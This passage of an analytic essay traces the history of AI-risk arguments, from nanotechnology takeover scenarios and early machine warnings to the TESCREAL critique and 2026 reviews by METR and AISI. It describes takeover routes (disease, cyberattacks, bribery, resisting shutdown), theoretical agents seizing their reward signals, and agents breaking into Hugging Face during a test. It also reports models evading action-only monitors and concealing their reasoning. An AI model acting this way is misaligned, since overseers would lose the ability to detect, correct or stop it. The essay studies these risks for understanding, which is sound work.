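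Another difficulty is that an artificial bacterium would have to work in warm, wet air, while experiments that place single atoms usually need an extremely good vacuum and often intense cold. A speaker in *NanoDebate* (2005) raised the same objection to Drexler's designs, saying that machines at room temperature with water around face different constraints from machines in a vacuum at 3 kelvin. The growing surface of a diamond is highly reactive, so stray water or oxygen could spoil it. Drexler expected to do this work inside a dry factory, but a replicator would have to carry an equally clean workshop inside itself and keep it clean while taking in raw material.

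These objections weaken Yudkowsky's use of such a machine as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, though none of them proves that the machine is impossible. A lower bound has to be something known to be possible, and nobody knows whether this machine is. Yudkowsky can still argue that a superintelligence would find some other method, but he would have to support that claim without this example.

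### Would an AI need it?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, relies less on nanotechnology. In its story, an AI called Sable gets the upper hand through an engineered disease and people's dependence on its help afterwards, and advanced molecular machines come later. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one possibility among many. They argue that people can expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how, just as a chess player can expect to lose to a computer without knowing which moves it will make.

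The comparison with chess is partly fair. Chess players start with equal forces, but an AI would start without hands, in buildings that people own and power. To get rid of people without endangering itself, it would have to stop them from switching it off and replace the work they do, such as running power stations and making chips. Nanotechnology appeals to writers because it would solve both problems within days. Ordinary robots could take over the work over a period of years. To avoid being switched off, an AI might use computer attacks, bribery or existing weapons, or it might be so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off.

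Nanotechnology mainly adds speed and surprise, and how much that matters depends on how well people would cope with a slower threat. Suppose a hostile superintelligence would have a 90 percent chance of success if nanotechnology were possible and a 50 percent chance if it were not. Lowering the chance that nanotechnology is possible from 70 to 20 percent, the two ends of Snodin's range, would then lower the AI's overall chance of success only from 78 to 58 percent. But if its chance without nanotechnology were just 5 percent, the same change would lower its overall chance from about 65 to 22 percent. These success rates are invented, but they show why titotal's arguments about chemistry matter a great deal to some readers and very little to Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly win anyway.

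A buildup of robots would also be easier to notice. A company or government can count robot factories and decide not to build more, while an AI that could make its own equipment from a few test tubes of protein would give people almost no warning. People who expect an AI takeover to depend on visible industry therefore have more reason to believe that laws and inspections could prevent it.

### From designed proteins to assemblers

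Both of Yudkowsky's stories begin with the route to nanotechnology that Drexler proposed in 1981, which was to design proteins. At the time, nobody could reliably predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler argued that engineers did not need to, because they could choose sequences that were likely to fold predictably.

He was right about that step. In 2024 the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of existing ones. General-purpose AI can now do some of this work too. In November 2026, OpenAI's "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" reported that GPT-6 models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets, although specialized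 biology models had helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 percent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a news report in *Nature*.

A binding protein has to stick to one kind of molecule, while an assembler would have to pick up a reactive part, carry it to a chosen position, make it bond there, let go, and then follow the next instruction, thousands or millions of times.

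At present success rates, access to a laboratory makes an enormous difference, which matters for Yudkowsky's scenario because the proteins in it have to work with very little testing. If a simple machine needed ten new parts and each had an 11 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten would work at the first attempt would be about one in four billion. Testing each part separately in a laboratory would take about nine attempts per part, or roughly 90 in all. A better AI would have a higher success rate, and it might need fewer new parts if it borrowed some from living cells.

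Even a complete set of working protein parts would be only the first stage. In his conversation with Open Philanthropy, Drexler described a device somewhat like a 3D printer, made of biological molecules and working in liquid. Its head would move in steps of about a nanometre and uncover chosen spots on a surface, where building blocks drifting in the liquid could attach. Drexler expected early versions to matter less than ordinary synthetic biology. The device would be too floppy to position small molecules accurately, so engineers would have to use it to build stiffer machines, and use those to build still stiffer ones, until they could do without the liquid.

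Richard Jones, a physicist who has followed Drexler's work for years, accepts that the soft kind of nanotechnology is promising. He told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how to get from it to the hard kind, though he could not rule it out. AI has made the first stage much easier, but Jones's doubt is about the later stages, and proteins that bind to a target do not resolve it.

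## How much of the case for AI risk depends on where it came from?

If Jones's doubts prove right and nobody ever builds an assembler, the AI in Yudkowsky's stories will need a different weapon. That won't affect the oldest warnings about machines, because the people who gave them had never heard of assemblers.

### Earlier warnings about machines

In his 1863 essay "Darwin among the Machines", Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, argued that people were creating their own successors by making machines ever more powerful and self-regulating. He predicted that humans would eventually become "the inferior race". He recommended destroying every machine, though he may not have been entirely serious.

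In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control. I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a machine good enough to design a better one would set off an "explosion", which could end in utopia or in the extermination of humanity. He thought the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* that if a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

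By 1960, these men had argued that machines could overtake people, improve one another and pursue the wrong goal, and their arguments did not depend on space colonies or molecular machines. But the men did not work entirely independently. Turing's sentence about machines taking control also mentions Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes.

All of them except Wiener appear in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the timeline that Luke Muehlhauser compiled in 2012 while running Yudkowsky's institute. He concludes that the ideas grew gradually as they passed between people over many decades. Some came from fiction. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", machines ordered to "serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere in every part of life and lobotomize people who resist. In Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a program that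 spreads from computer to computer learns to protect itself, gather resources and fake its own death. These stories show that somebody had thought of the danger, though they aren't evidence that it is real.

| Idea | Earlier version | What space and nanotechnology writers added |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will take control | Butler, 1863; Turing, 1951 | Drexler: states with such machines may discard their people |
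| Machines will design better machines | Von Neumann, 1949; Good, 1959 | Yudkowsky: a plan for a seed AI |
| A machine may carry out its orders harmfully | Williamson, 1947; Wiener, 1960 | The NASA team: a machine that repairs itself may remove its own rules |
| A machine may stop people from switching it off | Good, 1970 | The NASA team: a list of the abilities it would need |
| The first country to build one will dominate | Cade, 1966 | Gubrud: how copying speed multiplies a lead |
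| AI may rescue people from other dangers | Good, 1965 | Yudkowsky: nanotechnology as the danger |
| The future at stake is astronomically large | None on the timeline | Bostrom: 10³⁸ minds in the supercluster |

The futurists mostly added mechanisms and calculations. Von Neumann belongs to the histories of both futurism and AI risk, since the NASA team took its theory of self-copying machines from him. In a 1949 lecture, he suggested that machines above a certain level of complexity could build others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive", but he did not work out how.

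In his timeline, Muehlhauser credits Moravec, in 1988, with the argument that people should hurry towards AI despite its dangers because it could protect them from other dangers, such as asteroids and deadly viruses. The argument is older than that, since Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The timeline also leaves out Drexler, even though *Engines of Creation* suggested using AI systems to control one another. Muehlhauser calls the timeline incomplete, and some gaps may never be filled because the early discussions on the extropians' mailing list, which began in 1991, were private.

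One reader complained that Muehlhauser had cherry-picked believers. Muehlhauser asked who had criticized these ideas before 1993, and the reader replied that people don't bother to refute an idea until it becomes popular. The reader had a point, but sceptics had attacked one of the premises much earlier. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*, a book against the belief that the AI of his day was progressing toward human intelligence.

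### What exploratory engineering can show

The nanotechnology movement also passed on Drexler's way of arguing, which he called exploratory engineering. Its model is Feynman's 1959 talk, in which he asked whether all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin. The text would have to be 25,000 times smaller in each direction, which would make the smallest dots in the printed pictures about eight nanometres across, or roughly 32 atoms of an ordinary metal. That is enough atoms to make a dot, so Feynman could conclude that the laws of physics allow writing this small without knowing how anyone would do it.

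Feynman offered $1,000 to the first person to shrink a page of a book that much, and he expected someone to claim it soon. Tom Newman, a graduate student at Stanford, won it 26 years later, in 1985. Feynman was right that it was possible, but he could not have predicted from his calculation how long it would take.

O'Neill's plan for space colonies has the same strengths and weaknesses as Drexler's designs. His figures for spin and steel still hold, and nobody has shown that a rotating habitat would break the laws of physics. He was wrong about launch costs, customers and dates, which those laws do not determine. Drexler's designs have a further weakness, since nobody has shown how to build them with present tools.

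Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, applies to every computer that erases bits. A sound design for a space colony applies only to that colony, but it proves that at least one such colony could exist. A forecast about AI risk has to apply to the particular systems that companies will build, and we can't tell from physical law which of the many possible systems those will be.

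In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) tried to apply exploratory engineering to AI. They listed the method's earlier successes, including the theory of spaceflight before Sputnik, Turing's work on computers in the 1930s, and algorithms for quantum computers that nobody could yet build. They also credited it with the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which is an odd success to claim because hardly any of the initiative's money went to the machines Drexler proposed.

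Muehlhauser and Hibbard admitted to pushing the idea "a bit beyond Drexler's original definition". They considered a mathematical model of an agent, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, instead of a device that obeys the laws of physics. AIXI assigns a weight to every universe that a computer program could describe. Each extra bit in the program halves the weight, so simpler universes count for more, and AIXI adjusts the weights as it makes observations. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run the full version, although a rough approximation can play Pac-Man, so Muehlhauser and Hibbard relied on results about finite versions.

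Several of these results concern agents that tamper with their own rewards. Suppose an agent gets one point for each task it does correctly, has time for 1,000 tasks, and succeeds at 90 percent of them. Doing the tasks earns it 900 points on average. If it can take over the scoring in the time 50 tasks would take, it can award itself 950 points in the time left, so it will do that instead. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved that some kinds of AIXI-like agent would seize control of their own inputs. Daniel Dewey argued that an agent whose rewards came from people would try to replace those people with something more reliable.

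The same research produced possible remedies. Dewey proposed agents that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from evidence. This requires their designers to specify what counts as evidence. Bill Hibbard, one of the article's two authors, showed that an agent could avoid the problem if its utility function referred to its model of the world rather than a reward signal, and if it already knew something about its surroundings. Similarly, most people resist addictive drugs because they can foresee that addiction would change what they want.

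The proofs show what an agent will do *if* it maximizes reward, but it takes experiments to find out whether the AI systems companies train do that. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the attack the next month and reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. The incident would be just as worrying if nobody had ever thought of AIXI. It does look much like what the theorists had expected, although wanting to know how a score works is milder than taking control of it.

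### The TESCREAL critique

Some critics think the movements themselves are the problem. In 2023 the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, invented the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is close to the extropians' philosophy. Rationalism is the community Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and longtermists think that one of the most important things about our actions is how they affect the distant future.

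Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They wanted to explain why companies treat artificial general intelligence as an obvious goal, and traced the values behind it to the British and American eugenics movements of the twentieth century. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes their account of two waves of eugenics, an early one based on selective breeding and a later one that looked to genetic technology. Transhumanism and eugenics are connected through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

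According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, the old prejudices about race, class, sex and disability remain widespread among people trying to build general AI. Gebru and Torres argue that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while companies talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape responsibility. Torres adds that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up have nearly identical visions of the future. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman complains that the quarrel between these two groups distracts from more important questions, such as whom AI systems include and exclude.

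Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument. In their paper's abstract, they write that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose, but cannot properly test an "undefined" system such as general AI for safety. They want companies to build systems with a limited, well-described use instead.

In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker argues on scientific grounds that superintelligence, space empires and an escape from death are implausible. He also argues that believing in them serves the interests of very rich people. If technology is going to solve every problem, its owners can treat the growth of their companies as a moral duty and put off dealing with climate change or inequality. Some people who fund work on AI risk do also invest in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, for example, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and invested in both DeepMind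 and Anthropic.

### What the critics get right

Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label lumps together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays AI is responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space. Brennan also finds little extreme behaviour in what Torres reports about these movements. Most of what Torres describes is fundraising, talking to officials and advising people on dealing with journalists.

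But Brennan thinks the concept is useful for spotting assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share and rarely discuss. They both believe that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will help determine how it turns out, and that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. In the same way, Republicans and Democrats would look much alike to a medieval peasant, who would notice that both believe in elections.

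The history of eugenics doesn't show that the arguments for AI risk are wrong. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, and several founders of modern statistics also supported eugenics. Researchers who check whether a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with darker faces use methods that descend from theirs, and nobody thinks this discredits the results. The founders' belief in eugenics was a good reason to look closely at what they measured and why, and the same scrutiny should apply to anyone who ranks minds by intelligence today.

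Brennan says the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI could kill everyone within 30 years. Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes human extinction at about one in a thousand, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten. If the figure for AI were one in ten thousand, climate change would come before AI by his own reasoning.

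Brennan goes too far in adding that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Torres objects to the weight longtermists give to people who may never exist, and getting the probabilities right would not answer that objection.

The critics' engineering argument doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, and it is also a reason to worry about AI. If nobody can test a general system for safety, companies should be very reluctant to build one, as Yudkowsky also thinks. Gebru and Torres conclude, much as Drexler did in 2019, that companies should build narrower systems. Companies can still usefully test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping people make weapons, but these tests can only find dangers that somebody has thought to look for.

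### When origins matter

Where an argument came from matters most when people accept it on trust. If a hundred experts say that AI is dangerous, it makes a difference whether they worked it out separately or all read the same book. Suppose n people give equally reliable estimates, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation ρ. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

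independent ones. A hundred people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth about nine independent people, and at a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two. Nobody has measured ρ for the people who answered the Oxford survey in 2008, but they were all at the same conference, so it was probably not zero. The formula applies equally to critics who learned their objections from one another.

Studying this history can also reveal premises that nobody defended. O'Neill took it for granted that a technological civilization would keep expanding. Drexler assumed for years that powerful AI systems would have aims of their own, then decided that most of them need not. An argument that inherits such a premise can still be right, but someone has to defend the premise. We can test whether the argument needs it by removing it and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

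### Two assessments from 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is a good test case. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, rests on eight claims, none of which mentions space or nanotechnology. Three of them are that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it already knows about.

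Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, mainly because its models were not capable enough and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as fairly lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

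If chemists proved that assemblers are impossible, a hostile AI would have one fewer weapon, and the risk that Jurkovic and colleagues considered low would, if anything, be slightly lower. If assemblers turned out to be easy to make, the risk would still be low as long as the models could not design them, but it might not stay low for long. Nanotechnology therefore affects how soon the conclusion could go out of date. It would matter most to Anthropic's seventh claim, that the company has considered enough of the ways a model could do harm.

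The possibility of future generations around other stars does not change the probability of an AI catastrophe either. It is a reason to accept only a smaller risk, but the danger to people now alive is enough to justify checking how large the risk is.

The same test gives a slightly different result for another part of Anthropic's report, on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The worry that machines will speed up the design of better machines is the one Good described in 1959. Drexler and Yudkowsky repeated it, but it does not depend on them. Nanotechnology would become relevant if someone went on to predict how quickly a much more capable AI could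 do physical damage.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies the narrower question of whether people can catch an AI agent doing something wrong. Companies now commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

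AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and, when asked, are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running untrusted programs, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

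This conclusion needs only three premises: companies give agents long tasks, cannot guarantee how the agents will behave, and depend on monitors that are becoming less reliable. The institute supports the second premise with recent incidents, including one during its own testing, and the third with its tests of new models. None of this evidence depends on space colonization or nanotechnology. Having AI systems watch one another resembles Drexler's 1986 proposal, but a company would have a reason to do it anyway, since its staff cannot read everything that thousands of agents write.

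Neither METR nor the institute concludes that AI will kill everyone. Their findings lead to that forecast only if one also assumes that future systems will be far more powerful, that their aims will be badly wrong, and that people will fail to stop them. Yudkowsky once used nanotechnology to support the last assumption, and anyone who leaves out nanotechnology needs another argument for it.
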